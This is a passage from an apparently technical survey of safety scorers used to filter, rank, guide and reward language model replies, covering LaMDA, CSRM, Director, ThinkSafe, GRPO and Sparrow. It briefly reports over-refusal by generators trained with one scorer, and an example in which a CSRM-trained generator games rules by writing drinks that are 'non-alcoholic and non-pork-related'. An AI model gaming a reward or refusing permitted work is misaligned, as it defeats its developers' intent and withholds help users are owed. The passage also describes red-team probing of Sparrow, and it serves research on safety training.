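None of the guard models had an average calibration error below 10%, the limit Liu and colleagues treat as acceptable. The best one for judging replies, MD-Judge, averaged 11.4%, and Llama-Guard-3 averaged 24.0%. Most of the models were overconfident, with most of their confidence values between 90% and 100%. A model could give good verdicts and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts designed to get past safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9%.

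Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on a small labelled set, reduced the error for replies. Dividing by 4, for example, turns scores of 0.990 and 0.999 into 0.76 and 0.85. The order of the replies stays the same, so this method can correct overconfidence but not a wrong ranking.

### Why a good filter can be a poor reward

A filter only has to put each reply on the correct side of a threshold. A reward also has to rank the generator's replies, and a guard model with nearly all its scores close to 0 or 1 often fails to do this. Suppose 95% of a generator's replies to a request score about 0.99 and the rest about 0.01. In 66% of groups of eight replies, all eight score about 0.99, with only tiny differences between them. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges these differences along with any random error in them. Clustering does less damage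 early in training, when a group is more likely to contain both high- and low-scoring replies.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a more general explanation in terms of reward variance, the average squared difference between the scores of the generator's replies and their mean. When the variance is low, small changes to the generator's weights hardly affect its average reward, so the gradient that training follows is small. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls to one-eighth of its original value.

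The researchers tested this with a scorer that ranked every pair of replies exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them very similar scores. Its reward variance for Pythia-2.8B was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five reward models in the table above. Training with it raised ArmoRM's ratings more slowly than training with less accurate scorers. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in ArmoRM's ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with a scorer's variance and 0.94 with an average of its variance and accuracy.

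Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With the less accurate scorers, the gains levelled off sooner, and in long runs ArmoRM's ratings could start to fall. Accuracy is enough for best-of-n, where a scorer that ranks responses perfectly is always the best choice, however close its scores are.

### A reward model that takes written rules as input

Jiang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and Meta, built the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) to address several of these problems together. It takes a conversation, its latest reply and a set of written safety rules, and outputs a verdict and a graded score. When the rules change, the developer edits the text instead of retraining the scorer. CSRM is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general dialogue model.

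The training data had to make the scorer judge each reply by the rules. For each conversation, a reasoning model wrote one new rule that the reply would break and one that it would not. The researchers then removed some of the original rules at random and added one, both or neither of the new ones. The same reply could therefore be safe in one example and unsafe in another, so the scorer could not rely on memorising which replies are bad. The conversations came from existing datasets, and this step needed no new human labels.

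They also made pairs of stricter and looser rules:

1. A language model lists the kinds of violation within a category such as violence, and ranks them by severity.
2. It writes several versions of the rule, each forbidding the most severe kinds and allowing the rest. A stricter version forbids more of them.
3. A safety classifier applies two versions to the same conversations. The researchers count how many of the replies flagged under the looser version are also flagged under the stricter one.
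4. They keep the pair only if they can be 95% confident that the true share is above 95%. If there are no exceptions, this takes at least 59 flagged replies, and with one exception it takes 93.

The test was needed because the language model did not always write the rules as instructed. Two of the researchers then checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that still only 85% were in the intended order.

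CSRM learns from two losses together. One is the cross-entropy on safe and unsafe labels. The other is a Bradley-Terry loss that mostly compares one reply under two sets of rules, where an ordinary reward model would compare two replies:

R(x, y, rules) = log(P("safe") / P("unsafe"))

pair loss = −log σ(R(x, y, looser rules) − R(x, y, stricter rules))

The loss is low when the reply gets a higher score under the looser rules. The published formula reverses the two sets of rules. This appears to be a misprint, because the trained model gave replies in the violence category an average score of −1.38 when the rules forbade violence and +3.62 when they allowed it. Requiring a minimum gap between the two scores made the results worse, probably because some pairs of rules differ only slightly.

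The main test of calibration used CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with unusual rules that CSRM had not seen in training. CSRM's calibration error, measured with a binless version of ECE, was 0.076, against 0.169 for LlamaGuard-3, and its F1 score was 94.6, against 84.0. On WildGuardMix, where the rules are more conventional, the calibration errors were nearly equal, at 0.047 and 0.051. On CoSApien, leaving out the rules written for each conversation raised CSRM's error from 0.076 to 0.123, and also leaving out the pairs of stricter and looser rules raised it only to 0.141. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless credit these pairs with most of the improvement in calibration. The pairs contributed more to ranking replies by severity.

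CSRM follows its rules imperfectly. It flagged 84.3% of replies that broke a rule. Deleting the rule lowered that rate by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing the rule with explicit permission lowered the rate by 70.8 points. Explicit permission is therefore a more effective way for a developer to allow something. When the rules both allowed and forbade violence, CSRM flagged 31.9% of the violent replies, so contradictory rules can weaken the scorer without any warning.

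### Training with the configurable reward model

Jiang and colleagues then used CSRM to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open dialogue model with little safety training, for each of the five settings. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a separate helpfulness score. For comparison, they ran the same training with LlamaGuard-3 and with the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the safety scorer. The table gives the results for REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The combined score reflects both safety and helpfulness.

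| Setting | Combined: LlamaGuard-3 | Combined: Llama-3.1 | Combined: CSRM | Safety: Llama-3.1 | Safety: CSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab publisher | 2.76 | 3.48 | 3.60 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Film production | 3.39 | 3.11 | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Game development | 3.13 | 3.10 | 3.71 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Language learning | 3.13 | 2.83 | 3.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 3.84 | 3.90 | 4.17 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

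CSRM gave the best combined score in every setting. It also did so with reward distillation, a second method that trains the generator on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies collected in advance. The LlamaGuard-3 results for game development and language learning are identical to three decimal places, so at least one is probably a copying error.

With REINFORCE++, the generators trained with CSRM had higher combined scores than those trained with Llama-3.1 because they were more helpful, but they were less safe in all five settings. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to over-refusal by the generators trained with Llama-3.1. For language learning, however, REINFORCE++ with CSRM raised safety only from 0.81 to 0.83, whereas reward distillation with the same scorer raised it to 0.99. A developer who puts safety first might reasonably choose a different scorer or training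 method.

Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not specifically study reward hacking, or gaming. One of their examples suggests why such a study would be useful. The Arab publisher's rules forbid alcohol and pork, and a user asks for a story about teenagers having fun at a bar. The generator trained with CSRM writes a story in which the teenagers order drinks that are "all non-alcoholic and non-pork-related".

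## Filtering data, ranking replies and guiding tokens

LaMDA's developers made it safer without reinforcement learning. They used its safety and quality scores to choose which of several drafts a user would see and to select conversations for further training.

### How LaMDA learned to rate replies

Thoppilan and colleagues began with rules forbidding replies that cause harm, treat people unjustly, or misinform. The rules are strict enough to count medical and financial advice as harm. People then held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, totalling 48,000 turns. In some they chose any topic, in others they raised sensitive topics, and in the rest they tried to provoke LaMDA into breaking the rules.

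Three crowdworkers checked each reply. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of them found no violation, and 86% of the replies met this standard. A reply can pass even if all three raters consider it unsafe, for example when one objects to harm, another to bias and the third to misinformation.

For quality, the researchers collected another 6,400 conversations and had five crowdworkers rate each reply, with three votes needed for each label. A sensible reply fits the conversation and doesn't contradict what came before. A specific reply relates to this conversation in particular. If someone says they love Eurovision, "Me too" is sensible but not specific. An interesting reply is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity. Sensibleness alone would have been a poor target, because a program called GenericBot reaches 70% with only two replies: "I don't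 know" for questions and "Ok" for statements.

LaMDA learned to rate replies the same way it learned to write them, by predicting the next token. The researchers turned each label into a line of text, such as "What's up? RESPONSE not much. UNSAFE 0" or "What's up? RESPONSE not much. INTERESTING 0". The word RESPONSE marks the start of the reply, and the digit is the rating. The training loss on these lines covers only the rating, so the model learns to judge the reply without learning to imitate it. On lines without a rating, the loss covers the reply.

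To score a new draft, the system adds the word UNSAFE after it and reads the probability that the model assigns to the digit 0. The model has already processed the conversation and the draft, so each rating requires only a few more tokens. A separate scorer would have to process both from the start.

### Choosing among drafts

LaMDA writes several drafts of each reply and drops those whose probability of being safe is below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

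quality = 3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sends the top one. The researchers gave sensibleness three times the weight of the other labels because this worked well for all of them.

Suppose a user complains that a neighbour's dog barks all night, and the system produces these drafts (the drafts and scores are invented):

| Draft | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Quality |
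|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave out some food that will make it ill." | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 4.00 |
| "That sounds annoying." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| "Some dogs only bark when they're alone. Does your neighbour know?" | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 3.95 |

The suggestion to poison the dog has the highest quality score, so without the safety check the system would send it. With a threshold of 0.8, the system drops it and sends the reply about dogs that bark when alone. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.95, that reply fails too, and the user gets only "That sounds annoying." If no draft passes, the system must send a stock reply or generate more drafts.

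Above the threshold, the safety score has no further effect, so a draft's score of 0.81 is as good as 0.99. An operator can choose a different threshold for each product, but can't be strict about one rule and lenient about another, because the training labels combine all the rules into a single verdict. Thoppilan and colleagues call this a key limitation.

### Retraining on filtered conversations

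The researchers also used the scores to filter 2.5 million conversation turns taken from the pretraining data down to 800,000, then fine-tuned LaMDA to write the replies in the remaining turns. Fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, compared with almost 58 days on 1,024 chips for pretraining.

This step is harder for the scorer than ranking, because the scorer was trained on labels for LaMDA's own replies but here had to score replies from the pretraining data, many of them written by people on forums. A scorer trained on replies from one source can be much less accurate on replies from another, as the Pythia experiment in the previous section showed.

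### What the safety results show

The test used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. Each model wrote the next reply, and three crowdworkers judged it as before. The table gives the share of safe replies.

| Training stage | 2 billion weights | 8 billion | 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 84.8% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| With safety and quality fine-tuning | – | – | 94.6% |
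| With fine-tuning to look up facts as well | 93.8% | 93.5% | 95.2% |

Safety and quality fine-tuning reduced the largest model's share of unsafe replies from 12.0% to 5.4%. The smallest fully fine-tuned model was safer than the largest pretrained one, and after fine-tuning, size made little difference. On a test of this length, random variation can move a score near 95% by about one percentage point in either direction, so it may explain the gain from learning to look up facts.

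The fine-tuning improved quality as well as safety. On a separate set of conversations, it raised the largest model's sensibleness from 80.2% to 92.8% and its specificity from 49.8% to 77.1%. The published examples are more mixed. When someone asked how to poison a girlfriend, the pretrained model began to discuss whether anyone could prove it, while the fine-tuned model replied, "Don't poison her. What's the problem?" But when someone said they were depressed, the pretrained model suggested friends and then a psychiatrist, while the fine-tuned model suggested watching stand-up comedy until they forgot about it.

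These results don't show how much of the improvement came from retraining the generator and how much from filtering its drafts, because the model that scored 94.6% had both. The same score could result if the retrained generator still wrote unsafe drafts 12% of the time and the filter caught 58% of them while passing every safe draft, or if the generator wrote unsafe drafts only 5.4% of the time and the filter caught none.

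Thoppilan and colleagues credit the filter in their summary, but they didn't test the retrained generator with the filter off or the original generator with it on. Learning to rate replies may also have changed how the model writes, because both tasks use the same weights. The missing tests matter to anyone who wants to copy the design, since the filter adds computation to every reply and the retraining does not.

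### Guiding each token

Ranking only helps if at least one draft is good. A scorer can intervene earlier by changing the probability of each token as the generator writes. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of methods for generating text, calls this classifier-guided decoding. The method rests on Bayes' rule:

P(token | text so far, reply is safe) ∝ P(token | text so far) · P(reply is safe | text so far and token)

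The generator supplies the first factor on the right and the scorer supplies the second. If the scorer could predict perfectly whether the finished reply would be safe, the system would produce the generator's safe replies in their original proportions. Discarding every unsafe reply after it is written gives the same result, but here the system has to write only one reply.

Guiding token choice can take a lot of computation because the scorer has to evaluate every possible next token. PPLM, an early method, avoided this by using a simple classifier to adjust the generator's internal activations, but that requires extra computation at each step. FUDGE runs a separate classifier on the ten most likely tokens. PACER scores a sample of tokens instead and then ranks the finished drafts.

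Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, built the scorer into the generator. A language model's last layer, or head, converts its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Director adds a second head beside it, which gives each token a probability of being acceptable. Both heads use the same internal state, so one pass through the model is enough to score the whole vocabulary. The system then combines them:

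P(token) = P_LM(token) · P_class(token)^γ / Z

Here P_LM comes from the language-model head, P_class comes from the classifier head, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The developer chooses γ, and setting it to zero removes the classifier's effect. The formula has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with log P_class as the reward and 1/γ as β, but it applies to one token at a time.

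Suppose that after the words "I think you are", the language-model head gives "stupid" a probability of 0.6, "right" 0.3 and "tired" 0.1. The classifier head scores them 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. At γ = 1, "stupid" is still the most likely word, at 45%. At γ = 5, the value Arora and colleagues used for safety, "stupid" falls to 7% and "right" rises to 69%.

Ordinary text trains Director's language-model head, and labelled examples train its classifier head. The safety labels apply to whole utterances, so the researchers copied each label to every token in the utterance, including the harmless words in an insult. Tokens that don't occur in the examples have no labels, so in one version of Director the researchers added a loss that pulls those tokens' scores towards 0.5.

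### Director's results

Arora and colleagues started from BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 400 million weights, and prompted it with toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A classifier labelled the replies as safe or unsafe. In a second experiment, another classifier labelled replies by whether they contradicted the conversation.

| Method | Replies judged safe | Seconds per reply | Replies judged consistent | Seconds per reply |
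|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7% | 0.23 | 77.0% | 0.20 |
| Ranking finished drafts | 74.6% | 0.25 | 87.0% | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 | 88.0% | 7.35 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.73 | 91.5% | 7.56 |
| Director | 90.3% | 0.32 | 92.1% | 0.19 |
| Director with the extra loss | 93.3% | 0.29 | 94.2% | 0.24 |

Director did much better than the other methods on safety but only slightly better on avoiding contradiction, where PACER came close but was about 40 times slower. On ordinary conversations, all the methods scored about the same for word overlap with human replies. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Director again produced the highest share of safe replies, at 86.2%, compared with 71.4% for PACER and 66.6% for ranking.

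In the safety test, the ranking method scored drafts with the same classifier that judged the results, which gave it an unusual advantage. It should have found an acceptable draft whenever there was one, yet it still failed about a quarter of the time. For those prompts, probably none of the drafts was acceptable, which is the problem token-level guidance is meant to address.

Director's own figure may overstate its safety, because its classifier head was trained on the same labelled data as the judge. When people rated 150 pairs of replies, they considered 107 of Director's safe (71%) and 54 of the original model's (36%). They preferred Director's reply 67 times and the original's 17 times. Director is clearly an improvement, but it still needs other safeguards because 29% of its replies to hostile messages were unsafe.

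Director often responded to hostile users with placating lines such as "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings." Arora and colleagues acknowledge that its replies can be more generic and less relevant. One cause may be that small differences in classifier score compound over a long reply. If each token of a stock apology scores 0.95 and each token of a more direct answer scores 0.90, then over 20 tokens at γ = 5 the classifier favours the apology by a factor of about 220, before the rescaling at each step.

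For repetition, the researchers had GPT-2 generate text and automatically marked the phrases it repeated, so they didn't need human labels. Director reduced a repetition score, which gives more weight to longer repetitions, from 74.8 to 20.5. A simple rule that forbids repeating any three-token sequence did about as well, at 21.0, and a training method that directly penalises repeated passages did better, at 16.3.

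Less repetition didn't make the text more accurate. Given a headline about a woman who survived three days in a stranded car, Director wrote that she had died.

Because of the shared weights, training the classifier head made Director slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Freezing those weights avoided this, but only 77.5% of replies were then judged safe, because the classifier head had too little capacity of its own.

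### Later work on guidance

Token-level guidance also needs access to the generator's output probabilities. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* addresses this limitation by changing the numerical representation of the input instead of intervening in the choice of tokens.

*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) applies guidance to diffusion language models, which fill in a masked reply over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On one such model, LLaDA, guidance reduced the share of continuations that Llama-Guard-3 judged unsafe from 38.6% to 32.4%, and a more selective version reduced it to 29.4% while doing less damage to harmless text. On another model, Dream, the original version was safer than the selective one when it used very strong guidance. Choosing the best of eight drafts reduced unsafe output further than guidance did, but it took 256 runs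 of the generator, 32 per draft, plus the computation needed for scoring. Ranking can therefore still beat guidance when the generator produces enough good drafts and the developer accepts the extra computation.

### Safety data from the generator itself

LaMDA's developers looked for good replies in existing conversations. More recent methods have the generator write them. For one such method, ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues combined an instruction to refuse with a guard-model filter.

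There is a mathematical reason to prefer the generator's own replies. Let α be the share of its replies that the guard model accepts, and let π⁺ be the generator with its rejected replies removed. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any distribution r that contains only accepted replies,

KL(r ‖ π_ref) = −log α + KL(r ‖ π⁺)

The first term is unavoidable if replies must satisfy the guard model. In the earlier example, the scorer accepted 61 of 100 replies, so this term is −log 0.61, or about 0.49. The second term is zero only if r equals π⁺. Using accepted replies from another model usually increases it, as does the instruction to refuse, which ThinkSafe uses only for harmful prompts.

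A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a good model, and the experiments only partly support the argument. Training Qwen3-0.6B on replies from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 lowered its average reasoning accuracy from 45.0% to 39.9%, while ThinkSafe lowered it only to 44.0%. But for Qwen3-8B, training on the DeepSeek-R1 replies improved reasoning slightly more than ThinkSafe did.

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-0.6B. The safety figure below is the average of the harmful-reply rates on three tests and the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so lower is better. The times include generating the data.

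| Method | Safety average | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| Self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

In self-distillation, the generator writes replies while a frozen copy, given the instruction to refuse, supplies the target probability of every token. This method uses no guard model during training, yet it was about as safe as ThinkSafe, which suggests that the instruction accounts for most of the safety gain. GRPO didn't have the instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The guard model that filtered ThinkSafe's data and gave GRPO its rewards also judged whether replies were harmful, which may make both methods look safer than they are.

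Other results suggest that the filter played a minor part. For Qwen3-4B, the guard model rejected only 0.35% of the replies to harmful prompts. As expected with so few rejections, replacing it with WildGuard changed the safety average only from 5.1% to 4.9%. ThinkSafe was much more effective on this model than on the smallest one, reducing the safety average from 22.6% to 5.1%.

### When the filter removes the useful examples

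Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the instruction to refuse. They sampled five replies to each prompt, kept the prompt only if the guard model accepted all five, and trained on one of them. On Qwen3-8B, this gave a safety average of 21.3% (lower is better), slightly worse than the original model's 19.6%, while ThinkSafe reached 4.5%.

The rule for keeping prompts explains much of this. A prompt that the generator answers safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing all five checks, while one that it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance. The rule therefore discards most of the prompts the generator could learn from. Keeping a prompt when at least one of five replies passes would retain 97% of the prompts that the generator answers safely half the time. The experiment is strong evidence against the stricter rule, but weaker evidence about filtering in general.

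*PolicyAlign* (2026) addresses the same problem by choosing prompts without a guard model. It has the model answer each prompt with and without a written safety policy, then keeps those where the policy changes the model's behaviour most. Prompts that the model already handles safely provide little training signal.

A developer can also use the guard model's rejections to decide which replies need another attempt. *GR-SAP* (2026) generates safety examples for later fine-tuning, so that training for another purpose doesn't erode the model's safety. When the first reply is unsafe, the model is told to refuse and answers again, and the difficult prompt stays in the data. Generating the examples for one model takes about 13 minutes on a single H100 chip, and developers can reuse them.

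*STAR-S* (2026) repeats filtering and fine-tuning over several rounds. In each round, a moderation model keeps refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on them. The fine-tuned model then writes the examples for the next round, but training starts again from the original model.

### Cost, permanence and sensitivity to errors

The choice between these methods depends partly on whether the developer wants to pay once or for every reply.

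| Use of the scorer | Main cost | If the scorer is removed | What increases the effect of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Scoring and fine-tuning, once | The training remains in the weights | Keeping only the highest-scoring examples |
| Ranking drafts | Writing and scoring several drafts of every reply | The benefit disappears | More drafts |
| Guiding tokens with a separate scorer | Scoring many possible tokens at every step | The benefit disappears | A larger γ |
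| Guiding tokens with Director | A second head, plus joint training | The guidance disappears, but the shared weights stay changed | A larger γ |

The last column matters most when the scorer fails to recognise some unsafe replies. Suppose 1% of a generator's replies are unsafe but score higher than all the others. A pass/fail data filter keeps them, so they make up about 1% of the training data, or slightly more if the filter removes other replies. If the system instead picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, it sends one of these unsafe replies 15% of the time, rising to 63% with 100 drafts. More drafts can therefore make the system less safe, an effect called over-optimisation.

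LaMDA's two-stage design limits this problem by using the safety score only as a threshold and ranking the remaining drafts on quality. If an unsafe draft passes the threshold, a very high safety score doesn't improve its rank. The draft could still rank first on quality, since a reply that breaks the rules may well seem more interesting than one that follows them.

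## Using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning moves most of the computation used in ranking drafts into training, where the generator learns to write replies that score well. Developers can also combine reinforcement learning with ranking, as Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) did for DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They got their best results from the combination.

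### One training step

A step of GRPO starts with the current generator writing several replies to one prompt, say four replies to the staircase question. The scorer gives each reply a probability of being safe. The algorithm then calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score, 0.5, from the reply's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, about 0.32.

| Reply | Score | Minus the mean | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
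|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers motive and aftermath, no method | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.26 | 25% | 28.2% |
| Declines in one sentence | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.63 | 25% | 26.5% |
| Hints at a loosened step | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.63 | 25% | 23.4% |
| Explains the rigged staircase | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.26 | 25% | 21.9% |

The last two columns describe a toy generator that can write only these four replies. Each reply has its own logit, and the training step adds a tenth of the reply's advantage to that logit. In a real generator, all replies share the same weights, and the step pushes every token of a reply in the same direction, so a harmless opening sentence in the last reply becomes less likely along with the method. Over many groups, much of this effect on harmless sentences cancels out, because they also appear in good replies.

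The KL penalty has no effect on the first step, because the generator and the reference model are still identical. Suppose that later in training the first reply has risen from 25% to 60% and the last has fallen from 25% to 5%. At β = 0.2, the penalty subtracts 0.2 · log(0.60/0.25), or 0.18, from the first reply's score and adds 0.2 · log(0.25/0.05), or 0.32, to the last one's. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3. The probabilities stop changing when the adjusted scores of all four replies are equal, at about 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the same probabilities.

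Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train a reasoning model. For each reply, they estimate the divergence as

π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)) − 1

This estimate is never negative, and its average over the generator's replies equals the KL divergence. GRPO subtracts the penalty after dividing the scores by their standard deviation, so the penalty has less effect on a group of replies whose scores are close together.

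Guo and colleagues generated 8,192 replies at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the generator had changed by the time it was trained on the later ones. GRPO therefore compares a reply's current probability with its probability when it was generated, and ignores increases beyond a factor of 1 + ε. At ε = 0.2, a good reply that has become 30% more likely is not reinforced further. Guo and colleagues set ε to 10 in their first stage of reinforcement learning, because low values removed the training signal for many tokens.

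DeepSeek's KL penalty was also loose. Its coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps the team replaced the reference model with the latest generator. The penalty could slow the generator's drift between replacements, but it did not tie the final model to the original one.

### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of replies that all have the same score, whether the replies are all safe or all unsafe. Only the KL penalty still affects the generator, pulling it back towards the reference model. The standard deviation of the scores is also zero, so the training software has to discard the group or add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

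Groups in which every reply gets the same score are common when a generator is nearly always safe or nearly always unsafe. If a share p of its replies to a prompt are safe, the chance that four replies all get the same pass/fail score is p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. This is 12.5% at p = 0.5, 81% at p = 0.95 and 96% at p = 0.99. Larger groups lower the chance. With 16 replies, the number DeepSeek used, it is 85% at p = 0.99.

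Developers can also choose the prompts more carefully. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes the training of Beam, the first open model from the AI company Reflection. The team dropped safety tasks that the model already handled reliably before reinforcement learning. In a separate exercise to teach Beam to admit when it didn't know a fact, they sampled 16 answers to each question and discarded questions whose answers all got the same reward. They sorted the remaining questions into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each.

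Prompt selection cannot help with a behaviour that the generator never shows. Beam rarely admitted ignorance at first, so the team fine-tuned it on examples, about two-thirds of which admitted ignorance, before rewarding the behaviour. A developer who wants careful partial answers to risky questions may likewise have to supply examples before a reward can reinforce them.

### Sparrow's rules and scorers

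Sparrow answers factual questions and can search the web for evidence. It started as Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, given a prompt that showed good behaviour. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for it, including bans on making threats, giving financial advice and claiming to have a body.

To collect labels, the researchers showed a paid participant one rule and asked them to steer a conversation so that the model broke it. The participant then recorded whether the model had broken the rule. The researchers collected 14,576 conversations this way, each rated for at least one rule, and used 70% of them for training.

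The researchers tested whether specific rules worked better than asking people to look for harm. Participants who targeted one rule got the model to break it more often than participants who looked for harm in general, even though the general instructions listed the specific rules. Raters also agreed more when the researchers combined their answers on the separate rules into one verdict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than when they judged harm in general (0.37). General probing was still useful because at least 19 of 566 such conversations revealed harms that no rule covered.

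The rule scorer is a fine-tuned copy of Chinchilla. It takes a conversation and one rule as input and predicts "Yes" or "No" for whether Sparrow followed the rule. The prompt puts the conversation before the rule, so the scorer can process the conversation once and then check each rule with little extra computation.

In a test with 538 conversations, the classifier that judged each rule separately detected violations better than one that gave a single overall verdict. Given a random conversation with a violation and a random one without, the rule classifier would pick out the violating one 85% of the time and the general classifier 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. LaMDA's raters also judged each rule separately, but its developers merged their answers into one safety label and lost this advantage.

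The researchers trained Sparrow's preference models to predict which replies people preferred, using about 50,000 comparisons of Sparrow's own replies and 23,000 from an earlier project. They added an irrelevant reply to each comparison to train the models to score off-topic answers low. When raters marked every option as bad, the loss treated an imaginary reply with a score of 0 as the winner, which gave the scores a rough zero point.

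### Combining the rules with preferences

The reward for each of Sparrow's replies is

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

The researchers first put the preference and rule scores on a common scale, using each score's running mean and standard deviation. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.2.

Averaging over many rules weakens the penalty for breaking one of them. Suppose the scorer gives a reply a 100% chance of following each of 22 rules and a 1% chance of following the 23rd. The average falls only from 1 to 0.96, before rescaling. To rank drafts, Glaese and colleagues instead used the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n rule scores. The same violation lowers the geometric mean to 0.82. If some rules matter much more than others, a developer may want a method that doesn't let high scores on the rest make up for a serious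 violation.

The training prompts included ordinary questions, conversations with people trying to provoke violations, and hostile questions written by another language model. Sparrow also continued some conversations by playing both the user and the assistant.

### What each part contributed

Training on the preference reward alone produced replies that people preferred much more often than the original model's, but it also increased rule violations. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, as did adding hostile conversations to the training prompts. The model trained with both additions had the fewest violations, and people still clearly preferred it to the original. The comparison left out web search and ranking, so the improvements came from training.

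The full system, which ranked eight drafts of each reply, broke the targeted rule in 8% of hostile conversations. The participants who tried to provoke each violation also judged whether they had succeeded, and the researchers discarded "unsure" answers. The 8% figure therefore measures resistance to ordinary paid participants under one procedure, and a determined attacker might succeed more often.

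Reinforcement learning did less to improve the quality of Sparrow's evidence. When Sparrow ranked eight drafts and cited a web page, raters considered its answer plausible and supported by the page 78% of the time. A version with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning scored 76% when it ranked the same number of drafts, a difference within the margin of error. The reinforcement-learning version scored only 68% when it chose between two drafts.

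Training failed to reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had too little data for these rules, that Sparrow found convincing web pages supporting bad answers, and that people choosing the best reply didn't always know the rules. Lack of data can't fully explain the failures, because they had 1,022 ratings for legal advice and only 517 for threats, which are not among the failures.

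The reward also failed to prevent a harm that shows up only across many replies. When the correct answer to a question about people from different social groups was that the text didn't give enough information, accuracy fell from 87% to 65% after reinforcement learning. The model said "I don't know" less often, and its guesses tended to follow stereotypes. A scorer that checks one conversation at a time can miss this pattern because each guess may look acceptable on its own.

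### Rewards from small propositions

Sparrow's rule scorer needed thousands of human labels. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replaced most of these labels with a language model that checks simple statements about each reply. They had run into problems with human labels. For requests about self-harm, for example, some annotators had favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

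The first step is to decide what kind of reply each type of request should get. Requests for criminal advice should get a brief refusal without a lecture. Someone who expresses an intent to self-harm should get an empathetic reply that acknowledges their feelings and declines any request for methods. Harmless requests that mention a sensitive topic should get an answer.

A grader, itself a language model, then estimates the probability that each of several propositions about the reply is true, such as that it contains an apology, states an inability to help or judges the user. Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate on narrow questions like these than when they had to apply a long policy all at once. They used a grader trained only to be helpful because that version labelled forbidden content more precisely.

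A linear model combines the answers and adds them to an ordinary helpfulness reward:

total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the grader's probability for proposition i, and wᵢ is that proposition's weight. The sum also includes the probabilities of five broader classes, ranging from an ideal reply to one with forbidden content. In all, a reply has 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of reply the request calls for.

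To see how the weights work, suppose someone asks for help with a crime. The numbers below are invented, and the grader's confidence in each answer is 100%.

| Reply | Helpfulness reward | Refuses (weight +1.5) | Judges the user (−1.2) | Forbidden content (−2.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.5 | Yes | No | No | 2.0 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.9 |
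| Working instructions | 2.0 | No | No | Yes | −0.5 |

The helpfulness reward alone would put the instructions first. The weighted propositions reverse the order.

Mu and colleagues chose the weights automatically. They had a model write four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and used the written rules to rank them. For each pair, the weights were adjusted to lower

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

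This loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point, so making the safety terms any larger would not reduce it. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. The only human labels were for 518 replies, and the researchers used them to improve the grader's instructions.

### What Rule Based Rewards achieved

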